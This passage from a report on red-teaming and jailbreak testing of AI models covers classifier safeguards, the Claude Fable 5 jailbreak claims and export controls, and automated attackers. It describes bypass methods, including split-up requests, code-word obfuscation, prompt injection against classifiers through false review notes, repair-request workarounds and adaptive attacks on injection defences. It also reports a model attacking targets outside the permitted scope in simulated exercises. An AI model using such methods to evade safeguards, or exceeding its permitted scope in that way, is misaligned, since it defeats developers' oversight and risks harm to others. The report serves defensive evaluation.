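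Anthropic also expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Its case for deployment assumed that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that Anthropic would notice them and that repairs would be quick. It did not assume that testers had found everything.

### Two families of attack and a new design

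Further testing found two types of attack that the first classifiers handled badly. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces that look harmless, for instance by scattering them through a computer program, and has the model put them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, such as by calling a dangerous chemical a food flavouring.

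Both exploited the assumption that a safeguard can check a request and its reply separately. When a request includes an instruction to use "food flavouring" as a code word, the reply looks harmless on its own, but a classifier given both the request and the reply can detect what the reply means.

In 2026 Anthropic described a second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, which replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads each reply together with the request. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation. Anthropic therefore added a probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity, to screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.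 The finished system increased computation by about 1%. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Neither family was entirely new. Winners of the 2025 challenge had replaced the names of chemicals with harmless words, and participants in the earlier bounty had broken harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. Sharma and colleagues had also trained their input classifier to catch requests for replies that nobody could understand without seeing the request. But the attacks led Anthropic to a different kind of defence, which is one sign of a new class. Both families are best treated as borderline cases, like the multi-turn attack Crescendo.

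The disguises often made the model less useful to the attacker. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics, fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaks. The loss varied with the method, and Anthropic expects that attackers can probably find other methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate for any method it had evaluated. The rate is hard to interpret, because near-identical retries would lower it without testing anything new. The red-teamers also spent less than half as many hours as those in the 2025 challenge, who found one universal jailbreak.

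### Claude Fable 5 before release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that were probably harmless. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch.

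Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of the safeguards meant to prevent help with hacking. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside organisations found none either, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another partner tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. CADE, a digital-policy project, reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* that the US government had also tested the model.

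The bounty's null result is, by itself, only weak evidence that Fable 5 is stronger than the system that people broke in 2025. The 2025 challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 were no stronger and jailbreaks came at that average rate, a 1,000-hour bounty would find none about three times in four. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single success and the 2025 questions concerned chemical weapons rather than hacking.

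### What outsiders found in the first days

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim to have got round Fable 5's restrictions. He said he had used several AI agents to write prompts, and he published screenshots of outputs on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information already available in public sources. Anthropic also said that language models have a long-known weakness to being coaxed past their own refusals, and that doing so leaves the separate classifiers in place.

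That distinction is reasonable, because a user who gets past the trained refusals still has to get past the classifiers. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders could not easily check which model had written an answer. From the available description, the attack seems to recombine known techniques, with AI agents doing some of the work.

Researchers at Amazon made a second finding when they gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which it could do only by finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it remained unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding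 with the White House by phone.

The Amazon method was a variant of a technique that Sharma and colleagues had already seen succeed in the first bounty, in which participants restated forbidden questions in innocent terms. The Amazon version exploited the assumption that a request to attack software looks different from a request to defend it. It was hard to block because the harmless wording also accurately described a legitimate task.

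0DIN, which makes a jailbreak scanner, replayed its catalogue of known attacks against Fable 5. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The model was suspended before the test finished, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum. The drop suggests that the safeguards had improved, although the unfinished test exaggerates it. The 11 successes show that some known techniques still worked. This is consistent with the earlier test in which none of 30 public techniques worked, because that test covered only single messages about cyberattacks.

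### The export controls

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. Under these rules, giving a noncitizen access counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government was reportedly alarmed by the Amazon report and by another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Accounts differ on which finding mattered most. 0DIN names Pliny's jailbreak as the cause, while Anthropic and Kahn point to the Amazon report.

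Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding. It said in a statement on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

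This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave an attacker little that was not already available, but weaker evidence that the method was harmless. The researchers used known and planted flaws, many of which a weaker model could also find, so their test could not show whether the same wording would get Fable 5 to use its greater skill on harder targets. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but a harder test might have exposed some.

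Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a designer of early bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, to review the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the method was not a bypass. She says defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, so removing this behaviour would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including open ones, could already do similar work.

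Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so her account is unusually valuable. But Anthropic had chosen her, and most of the letter's signatories judged the policy without seeing the evidence. The controls are also a poor measure of how dangerous the finding was, because politics may have influenced them. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", may have helped bring about the controls. According to another report, which Willison quoted on his blog, lifting them might depend partly on a change in Anthropic's attitude.

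The government lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier blocked the specific method, but the extra false alarms support her second point. In a later essay, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

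Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it opened a new bounty for hacking-related ones. In August it relaxed the biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. June tests of the biology safeguards therefore do not fully describe the version used since August.

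### A comparison from OpenAI

In an earlier case, outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release in 2024 and caught it imitating users' voices, an unfamiliar risk in a new feature. Later that year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion still got past its refusals by putting harmful text requests into the past tense, a simple variant of a known technique.

More recent results from other developers' models are harder to use. Timm and colleagues reported that in 2026 FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those counts show how weak the models' safeguards were, but we can't tell from them what testing before release missed without knowing how much testing took place and which faults the developers had already found and accepted.

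### The cases side by side

| System and earlier testing | Later finding | When | Level of novelty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers: about 4,720 hours on a stricter prototype | Public challenge: one universal jailbreak and three other full sets of answers | Days six and seven | Variant or recombination | Serious within the test, though costly to find |
| The same classifiers, after the bounty and challenge | Further testing: reconstruction and output obfuscation | By early 2026 | Borderline new class | Potentially serious, with some loss of model ability |
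| Fable 5: over 1,000 hours of external bounty, plus other tests | Pliny the Liberator: claimed jailbreak | Within days | Probably a recombination | Disputed; general information, according to Anthropic |
| Fable 5: same testing | Amazon researchers: flaw-finding through repair requests | Within three days | Variant | Narrow; weaker models matched the results |
| Fable 5: same testing | Replay of a jailbreak catalogue: 11 successes | Before the suspension on 12 June | Known techniques or variants | Unclear |
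| GPT-4o: external testing before release | Academic researchers: past-tense rewording | Later in 2024 | Variant | Broad, across many harmful requests |

Five of the six findings used known techniques, or variants or recombinations of them. The sixth was borderline rather than clearly a new class of attack, and none depended on a new feature. For these systems, incomplete coverage of familiar classes was a more common problem than ignorance of new ones. Sceptics argue that a clean test result covers only known classes of attack, and in these cases it did not reliably cover even those. Testers knew about ciphers, role play, innocent wording and substituted words, but people still got through with them.

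The count probably understates how many attacks were new. Companies describe serious jailbreaks in general terms to avoid helping attackers, and at that level of detail almost any attack resembles an earlier one. Adding other cases would also change the result. Many-shot attacks, for example, depended on a new feature, and Anthropic researchers demonstrated them on models already in use.

### Why the record is a biased sample

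The public record of failures overrepresents findings that make good news stories and can miss the most dangerous ones. The Amazon finding became famous because a government acted on it, while the 11 attacks in 0DIN's catalogue attracted much less attention. Someone who finds a powerful jailbreak may sell it, use it secretly or report it privately to the developer instead of publishing it.

The public rarely learns about attacks that testers stopped. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report mentions several jailbreaks that red-teaming revealed, but the public version does not say how they worked or how many were new. Developers have good reason to keep such details private, since they could help people attack similar systems. Outsiders can therefore count some of the attacks that testing missed but very few that it caught, so they cannot use these cases to calculate the share of new attacks that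 testing finds.

The number of attackers also rises sharply at release. In the 2025 challenge, four of the 339 people who got past the first question went on to answer all eight. At that rate, a red team of ten people of similar ability to the 339 would have about an 11% chance of including someone who could answer all eight. A public release attracts many more people, and they all start at once, so a jailbreak on the third day may come after more hours of attack than the developer's whole testing programme included. Nobody knows how many hours outsiders spent on Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, so the speed of the findings does not show that the earlier testing was careless.

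Finally, people use "jailbreak" to mean very different things. Anthropic separates minor bypasses, which unlock requests that were probably harmless, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones, and has also proposed a framework for scoring severity. The meaning of "universal" has changed too. In the first bounty, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to ten set questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined it as a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Two participants in the 2025 challenge got answers to every question but didn't meet the contest's definition, because they used several jailbreaks instead of one. A developer can therefore truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak even when an attacker has obtained every answer on the list.

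## Choosing the scope, the access and the human testers

Before testing starts, a developer has to define what counts as a successful jailbreak. It also chooses the testers, which harms they should look for, how long they have and how much of the system they can see. Each choice can limit the search to known classes of attack, often for a sensible reason, such as wanting two graders to reach the same verdict.

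### A list of harms or an open search

In listed testing, the developer or tester names the forbidden outputs in advance. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models this way with a set of biology requests called BioTIER. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. A list lets testers compare models and measure how often stricter safeguards block harmless requests, but it cannot expose a harm for which SecureBio wrote no request.

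In open-ended testing, testers get the system and a broad question, such as what a dishonest carer could do with it, and report anything that looks harmful. This approach can find problems like the imitated voices in GPT-4o, which a list written for a text-only chatbot would not have included. However, its results are harder to compare.

A fixed list of harms restricts the search for new risks more than the search for new attacks. In Anthropic's first bounty, for example, participants tried to get answers to ten fixed questions but could use any method. A fixed list of techniques restricts the search for new attacks more. A team can fix either the harms or the methods and leave the other open, and its report should make clear which it fixed.

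Testers doing an open-ended search can start with a system's new features. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a remote browser, a terminal that runs code with limited network access, and connections to outside data such as Google Drive. Testers can ask what each feature lets an attacker do that they couldn't do with a plain chatbot.

Developers can also extend a list of threats by imagining new ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company worked with outside experts on four scenarios involving novel biological threats, which led to six new tasks for testing its safeguards. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting the tasks. These tasks go further than reusing old questions, but they still cover only threats that somebody thought of.

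### How little open-ended search developers promise

Many AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that explains how they identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers identifying unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming.

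The researchers gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. For each score, they quoted the company's framework, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on risk categories chosen in advance, such as hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and did not define a process for detecting new threats.

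Scores were also low for risk identification as a whole, which also covers known risks and how they could lead to harm. The median was 16%, and a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would still have scored only 47%. For risk governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, such a company would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries.

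These scores measure written promises, so a company would score near zero if it did a great deal of open-ended testing without committing to it, and could score well if it promised such testing but did it badly. The researchers acknowledge both problems and note that scoring involves judgement. The missing promises still matter because laws have begun to refer to these frameworks, and a company that never promised to look for unknown risks can stop looking without violating its framework. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

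### Threat models and definitions of success

A threat model determines which failures testers spend time on. For hacking with GPT-5.6, OpenAI prioritized three catastrophic scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that would let an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Such attacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. OpenAI therefore focused more on universal jailbreaks than on tricks that work for one task, because the effort required would rise steeply for an attacker who needed a new trick at every step.

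The strength of this argument depends on what happens after a failed step. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step of a 50-step attack. The chance of passing all 50 on the first try is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But if the attacker can retry failed steps, completing all 50 takes only about 56 attempts on average. The argument is strongest if the company notices repeated attempts and suspends the account, as OpenAI says it may do. A tester can check this by continuing after a refusal and recording whether and when the account is suspended.

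The argument also doesn't apply to harms that need only one success. A stalker who wants a single threatening letter doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and a team working from OpenAI's hacking threat model would have little reason to test for that case.

Scoring rules narrow the search further. When private firms tested GPT-5.6, a method had to produce prohibited output on several examples to qualify as universal. OpenAI then tried the qualifying methods on longer tests of hacking skill. Requiring several successes sensibly removes flukes, but it can also remove an odd one-time success that was the first sign of a new class of attack. A team can avoid this by recording unexplained single successes separately and giving someone time to investigate them.

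When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the hacking-related harms its classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. Such a list helps outsiders tell a failed safeguard from a request the company had decided to allow. It may also discourage exploration, because testers paid for each jailbreak have little reason to examine anything the company has declared out of scope.

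### Days, weeks and total hours

Companies often report red-teaming effort in total hours. OpenAI told SC Media that GPT-5 had about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming before its release in August 2025. At least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken it. That total could mean 500 people working ten hours each or five people working 1,000 hours each. The larger group would probably try more starting points, while the smaller one would have time to learn how the safeguards work.

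Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) argues for long collaborations. Anthropic found that repeated testing helped teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learn the system and discover more complex weaknesses. At critical times, Anthropic was in daily contact with these teams.

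OpenAI makes a similar case for the four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. Many of their testers had worked on earlier models and knew OpenAI's policies and its categories of harm. This familiarity saves time, but testers who have learned a company's categories may also let those categories guide their search. It seems wise to include a few people who have never worked with the developer, even if they are slower at first.

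### What testers are allowed to see

A tester using the public interface usually learns only whether the system blocked a request. Suppose a classifier rates how suspicious each request is from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. If rewording a request lowers its rating from 0.95 to 0.70, that tester still sees only a refusal. A tester who can see the rating knows that the change helped and can build on it.

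Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI direct access to these classifier scores. It also gave them prototypes of safeguards not yet in use, documents on the safeguards' design, records of known weaknesses and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. The testers could use several versions of the model, from one with no protection to one with every safeguard. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added layers of protection. An unprotected version also helps with grading, because testers can compare its answers with those from a jailbroken one and see how much the attack reduced the model's ability.

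For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, live classifier labels and the reasoning of its safety monitor. The monitor is a model that reads flagged conversations and decides whether to block them. A tester who can read its reasoning can see why an attack failed. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have this information.

Such access would plausibly help, but Anthropic bases its claim on experience, not on a comparison of teams with and without access. More access also makes a null result more informative, because testers who failed with the scores and design documents would probably have done worse without them.

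Documents can still influence where testers look. Anthropic shared them so that testers could concentrate on "high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly", but the areas a developer considers valuable are usually those it has already thought about. To reduce this influence, some testers could start with only the public interface and read the documents later. Testers should also repeat any successful attack through the public interface, because an attack that took three hours with live scores might take an outsider weeks.

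Testing a model with its safeguards turned off shows how much an attacker could gain from a jailbreak, but not how hard it would be to find one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and warned that the results do not describe the public versions.

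AISI had also turned off the classifiers for an earlier test, run before GPT-6 Astra's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The test made a valuable addition to the list of harms, but AISI took the idea from real incidents in which several companies' models had behaved this way.

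### What government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and AISI's joint testing of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provides some of the best evidence that human testers can find attacks a developer did not foresee. They tested several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models' release. Anthropic describes four findings from this work and a universal jailbreak that the testers produced with an automated system.

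One finding was a prompt injection against the classifiers. Testers added notes to the text, such as a false statement that a human had already reviewed it, and the classifiers failed to detect the attack. This broke the assumption that claims within a text would not affect how a classifier labels it. Prompt injection was already a familiar technique, so this is probably best described as a variant that exposed a neglected target, the safeguard instead of the main model.

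The testers also got harmful requests past the classifiers with ciphers and substituted characters, which were variants of known attacks. In other universal jailbreaks, they split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in a wider context. This too resembled techniques from Anthropic's first bounty, although the testers had tailored it to Anthropic's defences.

The strongest candidate for a new class of attack is a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful interactions so that standard detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address what it called the underlying vulnerability class, because it decided that fixing this one attack would not be enough. The new structure may have been the exchange classifier it described in 2026, but Anthropic does not say so.

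The attack required a different kind of defence, which is one sign that it belonged to a new class. But encoding was an old technique, and Anthropic's description is too general to show whether this attack worked by a new mechanism. The institutes found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and Anthropic does not say when they found this one. Anthropic also had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, though admitting that its design needed rebuilding is not especially flattering. The case shows that outside experts can find a fault serious enough to change a design, but it is weaker evidence that they found a new class of attack before release.

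### What the time to a jailbreak measures

AISI has tried to measure whether safeguards are improving by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain categories of malicious request. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

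Davies (2025), who works on AISI's red team, said in the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team took about ten minutes to break the first model and more than seven hours, about 42 times as long, to break the second. Davies called the measure "pretty rough" but regarded the change as real progress.

The two times measure different activities. On the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so ten minutes was roughly the time needed to apply it. On the second, the team needed over seven hours, which suggests that the obvious methods no longer worked. Davies does not explain whether the successful attack was a variant, a recombination or something new. The time taken doesn't settle this, because a team could spend seven hours combining old techniques or discover a new class of attack in ten minutes.

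Times also vary within a single model. In another of Davies's examples, biological misuse took about five hours and other harmful categories about ten minutes. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes such differences to how much effort companies put into protecting particular areas. A long time for biology therefore doesn't imply a long time for fraud.

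The attackers also changed. Davies reported that AISI's team developed more sophisticated methods whenever defences improved, and in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks. If the later model's testers were more skilled, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder that model was to break. But the figure compares only two models, and one lucky idea could have greatly shortened either search.

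The time to the first jailbreak would be a better measure of novelty if testers split it into two parts. They could first record how long it takes to try every attack on a dated list of known ones, and then how long it takes to find one that works after the list has failed. They should also keep testing after the first success, because a jailbreak that took seven hours to find might be the only one, or it might make dozens more easy to find.

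### Which people to ask

Companies use four main groups of outside testers. The table's examples involve different systems and rules, and its last column is a judgement based on each group's access and incentives.

| Testers | Example and effort | What they found | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private specialists | Four firms on GPT-5.6, for more than a month | Weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before launch | Harms outside their contract and the developer's policies |
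| Government institutes | AISI on GPT-5.6, in several rounds | Universal hacking jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Everyday harms that have little to do with national security |
| Bug bounty participants | Anthropic's first classifier bounty, about 4,720 hours | Partial jailbreaks, none universal | Anything the prize rules do not reward |
| Open competition entrants | Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, about 3,700 hours and $55,000 in prizes | One universal jailbreak and three other full sets of answers | Attacks that require inside knowledge |

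AISI found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, some of them worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and did not appear to reduce the model's hacking skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway, with plans for more testing and other barriers such as account suspensions.

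The private firms received comparable access to the system, including the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI fixed everything they reported but did not say how many of their findings were universal jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether AISI was better at finding universal jailbreaks. However, a month of work by four specialist firms, and the fixes that followed, did not make the model hard for AISI to break.

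Open competitions are useful for comparing models, because the same crowd can attack all of them. AISI and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in which people attacked models in many different situations. Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science. The relationship was positive but weak, with GPQA scores accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concluded that safeguards had improved mainly because companies invested in them, not because models had become more intelligent.

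Competitions and bounties also bring in people with unusual backgrounds. Anthropic values public bounties for the number and variety of reports they produce, and expert teams for finding subtle attacks that require technical knowledge. But prizes encourage people to stop at the first method that meets the rules. A small prize for unfamiliar methods that only partly work would encourage participants to report more of what they learn.

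### The system cards of autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6. OpenAI again used four private firms and reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies prohibit while preserving the model's ability to do the task. For hacking, OpenAI measured that ability with ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. The firms worked through a special interface that showed them which stages of the safeguards had blocked an attempt.

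Some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hacking jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier no longer produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench.

The firms found no qualifying jailbreak, but OpenAI's internal searches found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. Much of the internal work used the model's private reasoning and the text of the safeguard policies, which may explain why it found more. The jailbreaks found internally may also not have met the criteria set for the firms, so they do not prove that the firms missed a qualifying one.

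The choice of testers makes the comparison with GPT-5.6 less certain. In July, the universal jailbreaks that OpenAI described in most detail came from AISI. The jailbreak section of the September system card lists the four firms and SecureBio but no government institute. AISI tested Astra for unsanctioned attacks before release, but with the hacking classifiers turned off, so the test could not show whether AISI's experts would still have broken the safeguards within hours. The posts AISI's red team published from July to late November 2026 cover monitoring, cheating and unsanctioned attacks by models, not jailbreaks of public safeguards.

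Later versions can also lose protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it had seen jailbreak resistance decline and had adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz adds that this only partly solved the problem. Repeating a fixed list of old tests is a good way to catch such a decline, and is more useful here than an open search.

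Anthropic has also replaced its models quickly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. The bounty that found no universal jailbreak in June therefore tested a model that Anthropic has since replaced twice.

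## Searching for attacks with automated attackers

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks cannot give each one a month of expert testing. Zhang-Wei Hong, a researcher at MIT, told the university's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that lengthy red-teaming would not be sustainable for models that change quickly. An automated attacker can run overnight and try far more attacks than people can. Whether it finds unfamiliar ones depends largely on what it can change between attempts.

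### Scanners, trained attackers and research agents

Automated attackers repeatedly propose an attack, test it on the target, score the result and update the next proposal. There are three main kinds.

| Step | Scanner | Trained or optimised attacker | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Takes an attack from a library | Writes an attack or alters an earlier one | Writes a program that searches for attacks |
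| Test | Sends the attack to the target | Sends the attack to the target, often many times | Runs the program against one or more targets |
| Score | Checks the reply for known signs of failure | Rates the reply with a classifier or a judging model | Measures how well the program's attacks work |
| Update | Moves on to the next attack in the library | Builds on attacks that scored well | Rewrites the program |

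Garak is a widely used open-source scanner. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts. Its probes send prompts meant to provoke a particular failure, and its detectors check the reply for that failure, often by matching fixed patterns of text. One detector checks whether code in the reply loads a software package that does not exist, since a criminal could later publish malware under that name. Such detectors are accurate about the signs they look for, but they can miss the same harm in another form or count an unusually worded refusal as a successful attack.

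A scanner can show with little effort that a known attack still works on a new model, as 0DIN did when it replayed its catalogue of attacks against Claude Fable 5. A scanner will find only known attacks and their variants unless somebody programs it to combine attacks, as FAR.AI did by combining them at random.

### Published defences against adapted attacks

A scan that finds no successful attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard will hold against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say that such tests usually rely on fixed sets of old attacks or on generic automatic searches with small budgets. When they adapted their attacks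 to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The search for attacks used four methods. The first used a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The second trained a language model to write attacks. The third had a language model suggest changes to a pool of attacks and kept the best. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 people.

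A defence called Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the request. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one case, the attack presented the malicious task as something the model had to do before it could carry out the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

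MELON, another defence, runs the model a second time without the user's request and flags any action that occurs in both runs. The search beat it 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. This is some of the better evidence that showing testers how a safeguard works helps them find attacks.

The successful attacks used existing ideas, which Nasr and colleagues write are enough if attackers apply them carefully. They saw no measurable difference between the attacks that beat prompt-based defences and those that work on unprotected models. Their study is strong evidence that adaptive search finds variants and recombinations that fixed lists of attacks miss. The 90% figure does not necessarily apply to commercial products with several layers of safeguards, because the researchers tested each defence in isolation and assumed an attacker with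 plenty of computing power.

On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

If researchers reward an attacker only for success, it learns to repeat whatever works best. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, when most of their attacking model's questions came to contain the same word. If an attacker uses attack *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and that attack succeeds with probability *s<sub>i</sub>*, the average reward is Σ *p<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose one attack works 60% of the time and a second, which exploits a different weakness, works 50% of the time. Using both equally gives an average reward of 0.55, while using only the first gives 0.60. Training therefore teaches the attacker to stop using the second attack, although the developer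 would want to know about both weaknesses.

One remedy is to reward diversity as well, so that the total becomes Σ *p<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* + λ*D*, where *D* measures how much the attacks differ from one another and λ sets its weight. The attacker repeats itself if λ is too small and produces unusual attacks that do not work if λ is too large. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports both problems in earlier automated attackers. OpenAI's researchers tried to achieve both diversity and success, partly by having a language model brainstorm many separate goals for the attacker, such as getting advice on how to steal a car. Hong's team at MIT also rewarded novelty. According to MIT CSAIL, their method covered a wider range of inputs than other automated methods and drew toxic replies from a chatbot that human experts had given safeguards.

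Attacks can differ in wording and still use the same method. Padmakumar and colleagues measured how much attacks differed by comparing numerical representations of their text. By this kind of measure, a request for malware and a request for insults may be far apart even if both use the same role-playing trick. To reward new classes of attack, a scorer would have to identify which assumption each attack breaks, which is much harder to automate.

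Another remedy is self-play, where the target and the attacker train at the same time. Once the target learns to resist the attack that worked 60% of the time, the attacker earns more reward from the one that works 50% of the time.

### An attacker for goals it has not seen

Most trained attackers learn from classifiers that detect familiar harms such as abuse and sexual content, so they may never search for other harms. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain words. A large language model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then wrote the attacks. The best-performing reward scheme gave it 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for an attack in the wrong format.

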